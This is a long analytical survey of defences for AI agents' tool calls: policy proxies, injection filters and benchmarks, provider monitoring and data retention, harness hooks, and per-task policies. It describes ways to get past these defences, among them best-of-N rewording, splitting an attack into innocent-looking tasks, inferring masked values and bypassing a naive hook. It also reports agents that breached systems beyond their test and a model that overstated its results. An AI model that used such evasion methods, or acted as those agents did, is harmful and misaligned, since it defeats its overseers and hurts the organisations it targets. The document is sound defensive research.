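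Part of the loss came from the test's design. The policy was meant to refuse the request in ten of the 71 tasks and hold it for a person in two more, and the judge counted these tasks as unfulfilled whenever OBPE correctly refused or held the request. Among the 54 tasks in which the proxy should have changed the call, the judge found 71.7 percent fulfilled. Only five tasks should have passed through unchanged, and agents fulfilled 90 percent of those. Millstone acknowledges that five tasks are far too few to show how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work. For an organization whose calls are nearly all routine, both the gain and the loss would probably be much smaller.

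Shaping accounts for much of the benefit. Millstone added OBPE's functions one layer at a time to agents running on Claude Sonnet. With only the controls that refuse calls, narrow searches and drop records, 46.7 percent of trials had no trace failure. Stripping fields raised this to 69.4 percent, masking whole fields and guarding updates raised it to 88.6 percent, and masking sensitive patterns inside text raised it to 100 percent. A proxy whose rules can only allow or refuse calls would have fewer controls than even the first of these layers.

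Millstone also tested a setup that left the tools unprotected and had a second model review each message the agent wrote. The trace failure rate was 58.6 percent, about the same as with prompt rules alone, and the reviewer needed 930 extra model calls. It read the agent's messages only after the tools had run, when the data was already in the context and the records had already changed. This was only one design, and a reviewer that reads tool calls before they run would not have this problem.

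### What OBPE missed

In 1,065 trials with the full version of OBPE, four final answers contained a protected email address that had never entered the agent's context. The agents had worked it out from information the policy let them see. In another trial, an agent learned something about a hidden field from the number of records that matched its searches. The software recorded no failure, but the main judge counted this as a disclosure.

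The proxy had worked as designed in all five cases. Even when a proxy removes a value from a reply, an agent may still infer it by combining replies that are each acceptable. Millstone suggests blurring small counts and limiting the number of related searches, but he tested neither.

Millstone and his three co-authors work for Redpanda, which runs a production system of this design. They tested a simplified version on mock systems, with no production traffic. The test version doesn't use MCP, and it can hold a call but can't resume it after a person approves. A fault in the mock search engine affected 116 trials in the main comparison, but excluding them changes the reduction only from 41.2 to 40.5 points.

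The descriptions of each tool's data may be harder to reproduce outside the laboratory. The researchers wrote these themselves, so the proxy always had a record of what each field held. Existing tools seldom provide that information. Millstone cites a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers declared the structure of their output. For the rest, someone would have to write the description and keep it up to date, and any field they forgot would go unprotected.

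### AEGIS and its 48 attacks

OBPE needs to know what an agent may do. A proxy can also look for signs of an attack in the call itself, which takes less preparation. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a system of this kind. It adds software to the agent's program that catches each tool call, sends it to a separate gateway and waits for a decision. The gateway checks the call in three stages:

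1. It extracts every piece of text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting. If there is more than it can extract, it treats the call as suspicious.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database commands hidden in ordinary input, paths to password files and personal data. The content of the arguments counts for more than the tool's name, so a dangerous call can't escape by using a harmless label.
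3. It checks the call against the deployer's written policies.

The gateway then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for up to five minutes while a person decides.

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in its authors' test, but it also raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were database queries containing the word OR, which often appears in attacks on databases. On a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 95 percent of calls were delayed by no more than 14.7 milliseconds. Those delays would fit within Racioppi's 30-millisecond target for a refund.

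The perfect score says less than it seems to. Let p be the share of all attacks that the gateway would miss. If the 48 attacks were a random sample, the chance of blocking every one would be (1 − p)^48. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the upper bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/48) ≈ 0.06

A gateway that missed 6 percent of attacks would still catch every attack in this test about one time in 20. To show with 95 percent confidence that the gateway misses less than 1 percent of attacks, the researchers would have needed about 300 random attacks without a miss.

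However, Yuan and his co-authors chose these attacks from techniques that security organisations and earlier benchmarks had already documented, so they weren't a random sample. Anyone writing detection patterns would cover those techniques first, and the result gives no bound for new kinds of attack. The researchers accept that AEGIS may miss variants it hasn't seen. An attacker needs to find only one of these and can then use it repeatedly.

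Pattern matching is also unlikely to catch a refund to the wrong person, since the arguments look like those of any other refund. Only a written policy could catch it. AEGIS intercepts calls with software that runs inside the agent's own program, so it has the weakness that Son demonstrated in such libraries. Yuan and colleagues say it doesn't cover calls made outside the programs it has modified.

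### Perfect scores on easy tests

Most other tests of filters concern indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or a customer's ticket. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested two filters that work with any agent. One strips outgoing calls of information the task doesn't need. The other, called the Sanitizer, rewrites each tool's reply to leave out suspected instructions. Both use a language model and need to know the user's task, so a proxy that runs them must receive at least that part of the conversation.

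The tests used AgentDojo, a popular benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel and office work. With GPT-4o as the agent's model and no defence, 57.7 percent of attacks succeeded. With the Sanitizer, none did, but it lowered the share of tasks completed in the absence of attacks from 83.0 to 74.1 percent. Using both filters lowered that share to 58.4 percent without stopping any more attacks.

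The researchers also asked why such a simple filter did so well, and concluded that the benchmarks were too easy and in places broken. Agent Security Bench, another of their four tests, forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let an undefended agent choose its own tools, the attacks' success rate fell from 73.6 to 9.25 percent. In AgentDojo, some planted instructions overwrote information that the task required, such as the amounts on a bill. An agent that ignored the attack would still fail the task, and the benchmark would count the failure as an effect of the attack or the defence.

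They then tested increasingly hard attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, starting with the standard attack, moving on to instructions disguised as ordinary background information, and finally letting a language model revise its attack ten times using feedback from the defence. The Sanitizer stopped every standard attack, but by the end 30 percent of attacks had succeeded. A competing filter called PromptArmor let 75.5 percent through. OBPE's rules don't depend on recognising an attack, which may be why it held up better against its adversary. But the comparison is loose because that adversary received less information about the defence.

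The review *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises benchmarks for using fixed attack templates that don't adapt to what a tool returns. Publishing a test's code and data doesn't fix a badly designed measure either. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) examines how an MCP security test that anyone can reproduce may still report an outcome defined partly by the label of the condition under test.

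### Safe because nothing gets done

A filter can stop every attack by blocking everything, and Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that existing benchmarks reward defences for something close to this. In AgentDojo, only 6 of the 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after it starts work, so a defence can do well by forbidding any change of plan. The benchmark's planted text also contains very few helpful instructions, so a defence loses little by ignoring all of them.

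Their benchmark has 60 tasks with an average of 7.1 steps. In every task, the agent has to adapt its plan and follow at least one legitimate instruction that it finds along the way, such as a request to log in before paying. The researchers combined these tasks with planted attacks to make 560 test cases, and tried ten defences. These are some of the results with GPT-4o:

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
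|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI | Filters replies that seem to contain an attack | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | Filters replies that seem to contain an attack | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Filters replies that seem to contain an attack | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Progent | Updates the rules on tool use as the task proceeds | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
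| DRIFT | Derives limits from an initial plan and checks departures from it | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

ProtectAI and PIGuard couldn't tell helpful instructions from malicious ones, and stopped the agent from doing almost anything. PromptGuard 2 didn't interfere with ordinary work but missed most attacks. When it did detect one, it discarded the whole reply, including the information the agent needed, which is why task completion fell so far under attack. The Sanitizer rewrites the reply instead, which is meant to preserve that information.

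Progent is the closest of these to a proxy with a written policy. It did poorly because it had to work out suitable permissions during each task, and with a large set of tools its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked nearly everything useful. The shop's refund agent has a narrow job, so a person can write its limits once and correct them. Writing rules would be much harder for a general assistant that may need any of 40 tools, which is the sort of agent the benchmark represents.

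The results have other limits. Li and colleagues focused on older models because newer ones have probably seen the standard attack in training, and they concede that their attacks are weak against the latest models. They also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, which kept the tests running but removed a safeguard that many deployers would want. The ten defences they tested did not include OBPE, AEGIS or the Sanitizer.

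Tests of gateways already on the market also show that a low attack rate can reflect an agent that fails at ordinary tasks. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven MCP gateways, including AWS's, in their default configurations. Four present every available tool to the agent at once, and three make the agent look up the tools it needs. With GPT-5.1 in one common harness, Enkrypt, a look-up gateway, had the lowest rate of successful indirect attacks, at 11.3 percent. But the agent completed only 23.3 percent of ordinary tasks through it, because the model couldn't follow the look-up procedure and invented tools that didn't exist. With the more capable GPT-5.4, the agent completed 86.7 percent of tasks through the same gateway, and 38 percent of the attacks succeeded.

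Some of the benefit of look-up gateways was real. With GPT-5.4, agents completed about 86 percent of tasks through either kind of gateway, but indirect attacks succeeded 30.9 percent of the time through look-up gateways and 47.2 percent through the others. Nearly all the difference came from attacks that used malicious tools, which an agent is less likely to encounter if it sees only the tools it looks up. The kind of gateway made little difference when the malicious text was in data that a tool returned, such as a customer's ticket. Zheng and colleagues ran the main tests only once. They used no rules written for the tasks, so their figures show how much protection a deployer gets from installing a gateway without adding such rules, which is evidently not much when the malicious text is in a ticket.

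### Calls left for a person to check

When a proxy can hold doubtful calls for a person, its error rate depends on whether those referrals count as errors. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, re-examined the individual records from a test of their own filter, CASCADE, which can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. Its false-alarm rate was 11.7 percent if referrals counted as alarms and 1.51 percent if only blocks did. Out of 1,000 harmless texts, the filter would block about 15 and refer about 100 more to a person. Either rate would be accurate to report, but an operator would need both to decide how many reviewers to hire.

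The same audit found that the test set made the filter look more accurate than it was. To enlarge the set, the researchers had placed about two-thirds of the texts inside one of five stock phrasings, each used only for attacks or only for harmless texts. These phrasings raised the detection rate from 86 to 98 percent and cut the false alarm rate from 21.2 to 3.2 percent. Few researchers publish this much evidence against their own system, so it is hard to know how many other results are inflated in the same way.

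A survey of six defences for MCP includes one by Jamshidi and colleagues that combines signed tool descriptions, fixed checks and review by a language model. With all its protections switched on, task success fell from 93.5 to 78.4 percent. Only three of the six defences came with a usable false-alarm rate.

CASCADE can also use a language model to review doubtful cases. The model examined about a third of the texts and took 2.5 seconds on each. If referrals to human reviewers count as alarms, adding the model did not change the results, because every text that had raised an alarm still did. But it turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, which shortened the reviewers' queue but left them no chance to overrule the filter on those texts.

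## The case for monitoring by the model provider

In all of these tests, the deployer wanted the protection of a proxy. A deployer who uses an agent to attack others has no reason to put a proxy in front of it. Apart from the target, the company that runs the model has the best chance of noticing such an attack.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a case of this kind. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The attackers ran the harness themselves and used MCP to connect it to hacking tools. They divided the work into small tasks that each looked innocent, and told the model that it worked for a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80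 to 90 percent of the work. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, and over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

This is Anthropic's account of its own success, and the attackers had already broken into some of their targets. But a deployer's proxy could not have done better, because the attackers were the deployers and would have written its policy.

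### From one request to many accounts

A provider's monitoring usually begins with a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories such as harmless and dangerous. It examines a single request or response and can block it before anything reaches the harness. In the refund example, a classifier at step 7 could read both the customer's ticket and the request to pay $48. If a stranger had planted an instruction in the ticket, the classifier might detect that the refund request came from that instruction. The payment proxy can't see the ticket because it receives only the order number, the amount and the card.

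The provider may also have the model's chain of thought, but how much that helps detection depends on what the model writes there. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that intends to cheat, where a monitor can detect this much more easily if the model writes down its intention.

A classifier that treats each request separately has a weakness that attackers can exploit through repetition. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation independently has a probability p of getting through, the chance that at least one of N variations succeeds is

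1 − (1 − p)^N

If a classifier independently misses each harmful prompt 1 percent of the time, an attacker who rewords a request 200 times has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one version through, and one is enough. A monitor that looks at the 200 prompts together has an easier task, since hardly anyone with an ordinary purpose rewords the same refused request 200 times.

Reviewing a whole session lets the provider catch problems that depend on the order of events. For example, deleting a folder may be part of an agent's job, but it is a serious failure if the user told the agent to stop two turns earlier. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives continuing after an instruction to stop as an example of a risk that develops during a task.

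The pattern can also span several conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or which security tools can detect it (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*). A system administrator might well ask both questions, so the combination doesn't prove an attack, but it gives a reviewer a reason to look further.

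A model provider can compare behaviour across accounts more widely than any single deployer can. An attacker may spread activity over several accounts so that none looks unusual, or steal a legitimate customer's credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that Anthropic documented an operation in September 2026 against roughly 50 organisations, in which one agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from session to session.

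The same comparison could help the shop. Suppose a criminal plants one set of instructions in the help desks of 40 shops that use the same model provider. Each shop's proxy would record only a refund or two that looked slightly odd, while the provider would have 40 copies of the planted text to compare.

### Stopping the model

When a proxy refuses a call, the agent can look for another way to do the same thing. If the provider suspends the account, the model can't choose any further actions, whether they involve MCP calls, web requests, scripts or local files. The provider doesn't need to know which of these the agent planned to use. However, a script that is already running will continue, and a harness with access to a second provider can switch models.

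The provider can also replace its monitor without asking thousands of deployers to install anything. Between April 20 and September 11, 2026, Anthropic offered rewards to people who could get past its biological weapons classifiers, and tested three generations of production classifiers. It then ran an automated attacker against each generation on the same eight questions. In all 24 combinations of question and generation, the attacker matched or beat the best human submission. It took 24 to 48 hours, while people took weeks to months. These classifiers screen for a narrow kind of dangerous knowledge, so the result doesn't show how well a provider would judge tool calls, but it suggests that a provider can find the weak points of its own monitor within days.

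A provider can also train its next model to be less likely to misbehave, whereas a deployer or proxy operator can only block misbehaviour when it occurs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then reviewed the reasoning that one of the models involved had written during training, and found that the model had sometimes been rewarded after probing computer systems outside its task. This probing became more common over part of the training run. OpenAI says it is now adding training against such behaviour.

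### What OpenAI's own agents showed

The Hugging Face incident is a useful test because OpenAI was both provider and deployer. It ran the model and the harness and controlled the network, so it had access to nearly everything a monitor could use, but detection was still slow. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until July 19.

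OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning, but had concentrated on agents that its staff used for programming. The agents in the incident were taking a cybersecurity test in a research environment, where there was less monitoring and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI also had a warning on June 27, when a security tool detected agents from the same kind of test scanning the internal network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

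Afterwards, OpenAI examined whether the protections it gives customers would have caught the agents. Its August 2026 technical report on the incident concludes that they would have, on the basis of several tests:

- OpenAI evaluated the classifiers that screen for dangerous cyber tasks. They would have flagged the models' responses in the test as unsafe.
- It measured how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. With the harness and standing instructions of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, this tendency could fall to less than 1 percent of its level under the lighter instructions used for research models.
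- It tried Codex's "auto-review" mode on recorded runs from the incident. In this mode, a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and can block a call or ask the user to confirm it. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

The classifier result doesn't establish that the classifier could distinguish an agent exceeding its instructions from one following them, which a security firm with a legitimate use for the model would need. The agents were assigned to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, so their responses would have looked dangerous even if they had never left the test environment. A classifier that flags all such work would have stopped the incident, but it would also have stopped the test.

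The Codex result concerns prevention. Better instructions made the behaviour rarer, whether or not anyone was watching.

Auto-review comes closest to a test of monitoring, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't give the number of runs, the share of dangerous actions flagged or the rate of false alarms. Flagging most dangerous actions might be enough if the first flag ends the run, because a long attack gives the reviewer many chances to catch it. If the agent is only refused and tries something else, the actions the reviewer missed matter a great deal. Auto-review also acts on each call before the harness carries it out, so its success would support checks inside the harness as much as monitoring at the model.

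OpenAI has since deployed monitoring that examines reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity for signs of deception, sabotage, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running in July. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That rule addresses what went wrong on June 27 more directly than a better detector would.

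This claim is made with hindsight, since OpenAI expanded the system after learning what its agents had done. It also doesn't include a false-alarm rate, and people soon become less likely to respond to a monitor that pages them too often. OpenAI was still confident enough to extend the system, and by November 2026 it was monitoring its frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools, and in most settings inside and outside the company.

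### Someone has to keep the data

OpenAI can read everything its own agents write, but many business customers have zero data retention contracts, which stop a provider from keeping their prompts and responses. A classifier can still examine each request as it passes through, and Anthropic keeps the classifier's results even under these contracts. But a monitor can't compare a new request with earlier ones that weren't kept.

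Anthropic resolved this at first by limiting which conversations it kept, for how long, and who could read them. From June 9, 2026, it required conversations with its Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days. This group includes Fable 5 and any later models of similar ability that Anthropic designates. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations. If the automated system flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. After 30 days, Anthropic would delete everything except flagged material and anything the law required it to keep.

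*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses objected and declined to use Fable 5, and that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, wouldn't evaluate the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Such organisations have practical reasons to want no copy of their data to exist. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including logs that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, since it had never held their data.

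In an August risk report, Anthropic conceded that its data retention rule would be unpopular and that it might lose business as a result. In a passage that Axios quotes, it defended retention as "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". A week later, OpenAI proposed to look for the same attacks while leaving the data with the customer.

### Private Safety Processing, step by step

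OpenAI previewed this system on August 19, 2026. If the shop were a large company with zero data retention, its agent's traffic would go through these steps:

1. The harness sends a request to OpenAI. The existing classifiers examine it, and the model responds.
2. The prompt and response go into storage on infrastructure that the shop controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to hold them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the shop controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.
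3. Automated software reads related interactions together and looks for patterns of misuse, or for an agent that has gone beyond its authority.
4. If it finds one, the shop receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity, with none of the content.
5. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to take action against the account.
6. The shop investigates with its own records. It can send OpenAI some of the content if it wants to appeal or explain what its agent was doing.

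The one exception is images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI still keeps these images and has people review them, because US law requires providers to report such material.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero data retention in this design means OpenAI keeps nothing, while the customer or its cloud company keeps quite a lot. He argues that a system can't detect behaviour over time without storing some data, and that the new arrangement shifts investigation to the customer. He thinks the design is feasible but expects verifying it to be the hard part.

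OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical paper in September. The rollout did start that month, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026) reported that by late November, OpenAI's product page listed Private Safety Processing as one of two parts of a business package called Private Intelligence. Neither article mentions a technical paper. OpenAI's August description leaves out how the software identifies related interactions, how far back it looks and how often it is wrong.

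### Anthropic moves the data too

On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which also lets customers hold the data. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. So for several weeks Anthropic let some of its largest customers go without the cross-request monitoring it had called essential in August. Presumably it judged the risk from vetted companies tolerable, but the episode also shows how much a provider's monitoring depends on what its customers will accept.

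Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that customers using Mythos and Fable models must still keep 30 days of prompts and responses, but can store them in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software runs what its head of safeguards for those models calls occasional 15-minute scans. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the flagged transcripts' ID numbers. The customer's security team looks up the transcripts, decides what happened and reports back. Anthropic receives an alert and some metadata but can't open the transcripts. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, says the public beta opened on November 23.

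The two companies have therefore reached similar designs from opposite starting points. In both, the provider writes the detector and the customer holds the evidence. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, written before the beta opened, criticises both, arguing that software has to unlock and read the data wherever it is stored, so a promise about what employees can see does not cover the provider's systems. At that time, neither company had published an independent audit or its criteria for unsafe activity.

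Giving the evidence to the customer also changes who handles mistakes, and there may be many. If ten sessions in a hypothetical million were malicious, a monitor that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged one harmless session in a thousand would produce about 1,009 alerts, of which 1,000 would be false. Someone would have to read the transcripts to find the nine. Anthropic accepts that human review still helps confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, and customers in regulated industries told it that the reviewers had to be their own staff. Under OpenAI's design, the provider may have to rely on a category and a severity rating when deciding whether to suspend a customer. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI has said little about how it will deal with false alarms beyond offering customers a way to appeal.

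A customer's own reviewers are a good choice if the danger is a stolen password or a misbehaving agent, but not if the customer is the attacker, as in the GTG-1002 case, because the full alert would go to the attacker. Both companies reduce this risk by limiting these programmes to eligible organisations and still receiving a signal themselves. The risk would remain if an approved company had a dishonest employee in its security team.

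These designs might also weaken the provider's most distinctive advantage, its ability to compare customers. If the 40 shops with the same planted text each kept their own transcripts, a provider that received 40 alerts marked "fraud, medium" couldn't tell from the labels that one criminal was behind them all. The software could share a fingerprint of the planted text instead of the text itself, but the companies' announcements don't mention such a feature.

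On November 25, OpenAI announced that a small group of customers was testing Private Inference, which isolates their data while the model is running, using protected hardware and controls that customers can verify. In a talk called *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues that encryption and remote attestation, by which a computer proves what software it is running, can support strong safeguards without routine human access. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems. Updates are awkward for the provider's case because customers who trust the monitor on the basis of having verified one version have to verify the next one too. A provider that replaces its classifiers every couple of months will either give customers a lot of work or ask them for more trust.

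### Outside the provider's view

Each provider sees only the traffic that goes to its own models. If the shop's support agent runs on one company's model and its accounting agent on another's, neither provider can follow a fraud that passes between the two agents. Providers also can't see how an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, is used when a deployer runs it on their own hardware. GTG-1002 could have used such a model, and Anthropic would not have seen its activity.

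Providers answer this implicitly by watching their most capable models most closely. Anthropic applies its retention rule only to Mythos-class models, because it considers them substantially more capable than earlier ones. An attacker who switches to a weaker model to avoid monitoring gives up some of that capability. This answer is reasonable as long as the best models are available only through companies that monitor them. It does little for the shop, though, because a fraudulent refund doesn't require a very capable model.

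The company that develops a model isn't always the one that runs it. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, when customers reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company processes the data. Help Net Security reports that under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, those companies also operate the monitoring, and the data stays within their environments. If an attacker spread accounts across Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own API, each operator might see only part of the pattern.

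A provider usually relies on the harness to report what a tool did, so it couldn't detect a false report that the refund in step 7 had gone through. It also wouldn't learn about the rule in step 8 that closed the customer's account, because nothing about the closure was sent back to the model. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so anyone who relied on its transcripts alone would have overestimated the damage.

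Providers can narrow this gap by running more of the agent themselves, as the shop's provider already does with the web search in step 5. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents that each have their own computer and go through a separate check before they act. A provider that hosts the agent's computer can read a script's code and also observe what the script does there. However, that provider has taken over much of the deployer's role, and it still cannot access the payment company's records.

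Review across sessions and accounts, the kind of monitoring that makes the provider's case distinctive, is also slow. A classifier can stop a single response before the harness receives it, but this wider review has to wait until there is a pattern to find, and an occasional scan of stored conversations will find it later still. An alert after a day could save most of the targets of an espionage campaign that lasts weeks, but it would come too late to prevent the shop's $48 loss.

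## The case for monitoring inside the deployer's own system

When the shop's agent proposes a $48 refund, the model provider can read the customer's ticket and the payment proxy can read the amount. The shop has information that neither of them receives. A manager may have decided last week that the agent should refund only parcels at least ten days late, or the fraud team may already be watching this customer. The shop can also find out which files the script that calculated the refund opened, because the script ran on the shop's own machine.

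Monitoring in the harness or on the host machine can use all of this. If the model is remote, the conversation still goes to its provider, but the monitoring doesn't have to send anything else. The shop's rules, customer records and machine logs can stay where they are. That should appeal to the companies that declined to use Fable 5 because of Anthropic's retention rule.

### Hooks before and after each call

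A hook is code that the deployer attaches to the harness, which runs it automatically at a set point, such as just before a tool call. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* works through an example in Claude Code, in which the model wants to delete a folder with the command "rm -rf /tmp/build":

1. Before running the command, Claude Code checks whether any hook covers it. One does, because the deployer registered a hook for shell commands that begin with "rm".
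2. Claude Code starts the hook, a short script, and passes it the tool's name and the full command.
3. The script finds the text "rm -rf" and returns a decision to deny the call, with a reason.
4. Claude Code doesn't run the command, and it shows the model the reason.

If the script finds nothing, it returns no decision and the harness's usual permission checks apply. The script is only an illustration and would be a weak safeguard, since "rm -r -f" deletes the same folder but doesn't contain the forbidden text. A hook on the refund tool could be a better safeguard, because each of that tool's arguments has a fixed meaning. The hook could search the shop's database for an earlier refund on order 7731 and refuse a second one.

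Other hooks run after a call and can record its result. In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, a hook can also change a call's arguments or add text to the conversation. AEGIS intercepts calls at about the same point.

A company can't rely on hooks that its employees can switch off. Claude Code therefore has managed settings, which administrators control. Users can't disable the hooks defined there, and administrators can block hooks that users add. A hook saved only in the settings file on a user's own computer won't run in cloud sessions of Claude Code, because those sessions don't read that file.

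### A common format for traces

A harness can also write a trace of everything it does. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for traces so that one program can read those written by many others. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a record, called a span, for each operation, such as invoking an agent or executing a tool. The fields include the agent's name and version, the model and an identifier for the conversation. An investigator could use that identifier to group all the calls in the refund, which is hard to do from MCP requests alone.

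Including the text of messages in a trace is optional, so a trace might show that the agent ran the refund tool but not what the customer wrote. When the shop's agent asks the courier's agent for a delivery record, the shop's trace covers only its own side of the exchange.

The format is also unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including the addition of MCP in 1.39, and gives their status in May 2026 as "Development". OpenTelemetry's *Moved* now directs readers to a separate repository, which TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for running AI models, describes as still in development. A deployer can use the conventions today but should expect to rewrite some of its reports when the fields change.

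### Sapien: a policy for each task

A fixed rule in a hook can't check whether the current task calls for an action. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of an assistant that can send money. Sending money is right if the user asks the assistant to refund the person who paid them last week, but it is theft if the user asks for a summary of their inbox. A fixed rule has to permit the payment in both cases or forbid it in both.

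Sapien writes a new policy for every task. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the user's request and the tool descriptions into rules. It doesn't read emails, web pages or tool results at this stage, so text an attacker has planted in them can't influence the rules. During the task, Sapien checks every proposed tool call against the policy, mostly with ordinary code.

The policy describes permitted sequences of calls. In Sapien's language, part of a policy for the shop might look like this:

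```
read_ticket@t . look_up_order(order=PREDICATE(in_ticket))@o .
issue_refund(order=PREDICATE(same_order),
             amount=PREDICATE(at_most_paid))
```

A dot means "then", and "@o" saves a call and its result under the name o. The predicates are short Python functions that the language model writes along with the policy. Here they check that the order number appears in the ticket, and that the refund matches the order the agent looked up and doesn't exceed what the customer paid. The agent can issue only one refund, and only after the look-up. The shop's Cedar rule couldn't express this because it applies to each request separately. A policy for the whole job would also have to permit the script, the web search and the email.

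The harness calls Sapien when a request arrives, before each tool call, and after a permitted call returns. Sapien has to track how far the agent has got, which may be ambiguous. Suppose a user asks an agent to forward an invoice and to answer a question from Bob. The agent searches the inbox twice, and it is not yet clear which search belongs to which task. Sapien keeps both possibilities, each as a pair (q, ρ), where q is a position in the policy and ρ is the set of saved results. It permits the next call if at least one pair allows it, then discards the pairs that the call rules out.

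Sometimes an agent can't know what a task involves until it has started. If a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, Sapien first permits only fetching the list, then writes the rest of the policy from what the list contains. An attacker who can edit the list can therefore get permission for a task of their own. Tiffany and colleagues accept this risk because the user chose to delegate to that page. For conditions that code can't check, such as whether an email fairly summarises a document, Sapien asks another model a narrow yes-or-no question. An attacker who fools that model gets past that one condition, but the rules on recipients and the order of calls still apply.

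### How well Sapien's policies held

Many security tests plant an attack and count how often it succeeds, so the result depends partly on the model's own resistance. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, and asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They combined automatic checks with a search by an adversarial agent, and judged the remaining cases by hand. The tests used AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with 32 applications and more than 600 tools. They compared the policy with one that only listed the tools an agent could use for the task.

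| Attacks ruled out | List of tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, range over four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, range over four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

In AgentDojo, most of the protection came from withholding tools the task didn't need, which a simple list can do. The Toolathlon attacks misused tools the task did need. Sapien's detailed rules made a much larger difference there, but in the full set a hijacked agent could still carry out about a third of the attacks. More than four-fifths of the remaining attacks on each benchmark depended on meaning, usually in text the agent was supposed to produce. For example, one attacker wanted a summary of interview feedback to call a rejected job candidate a "strong hire", which a rule about which file the agent may write can't prevent.

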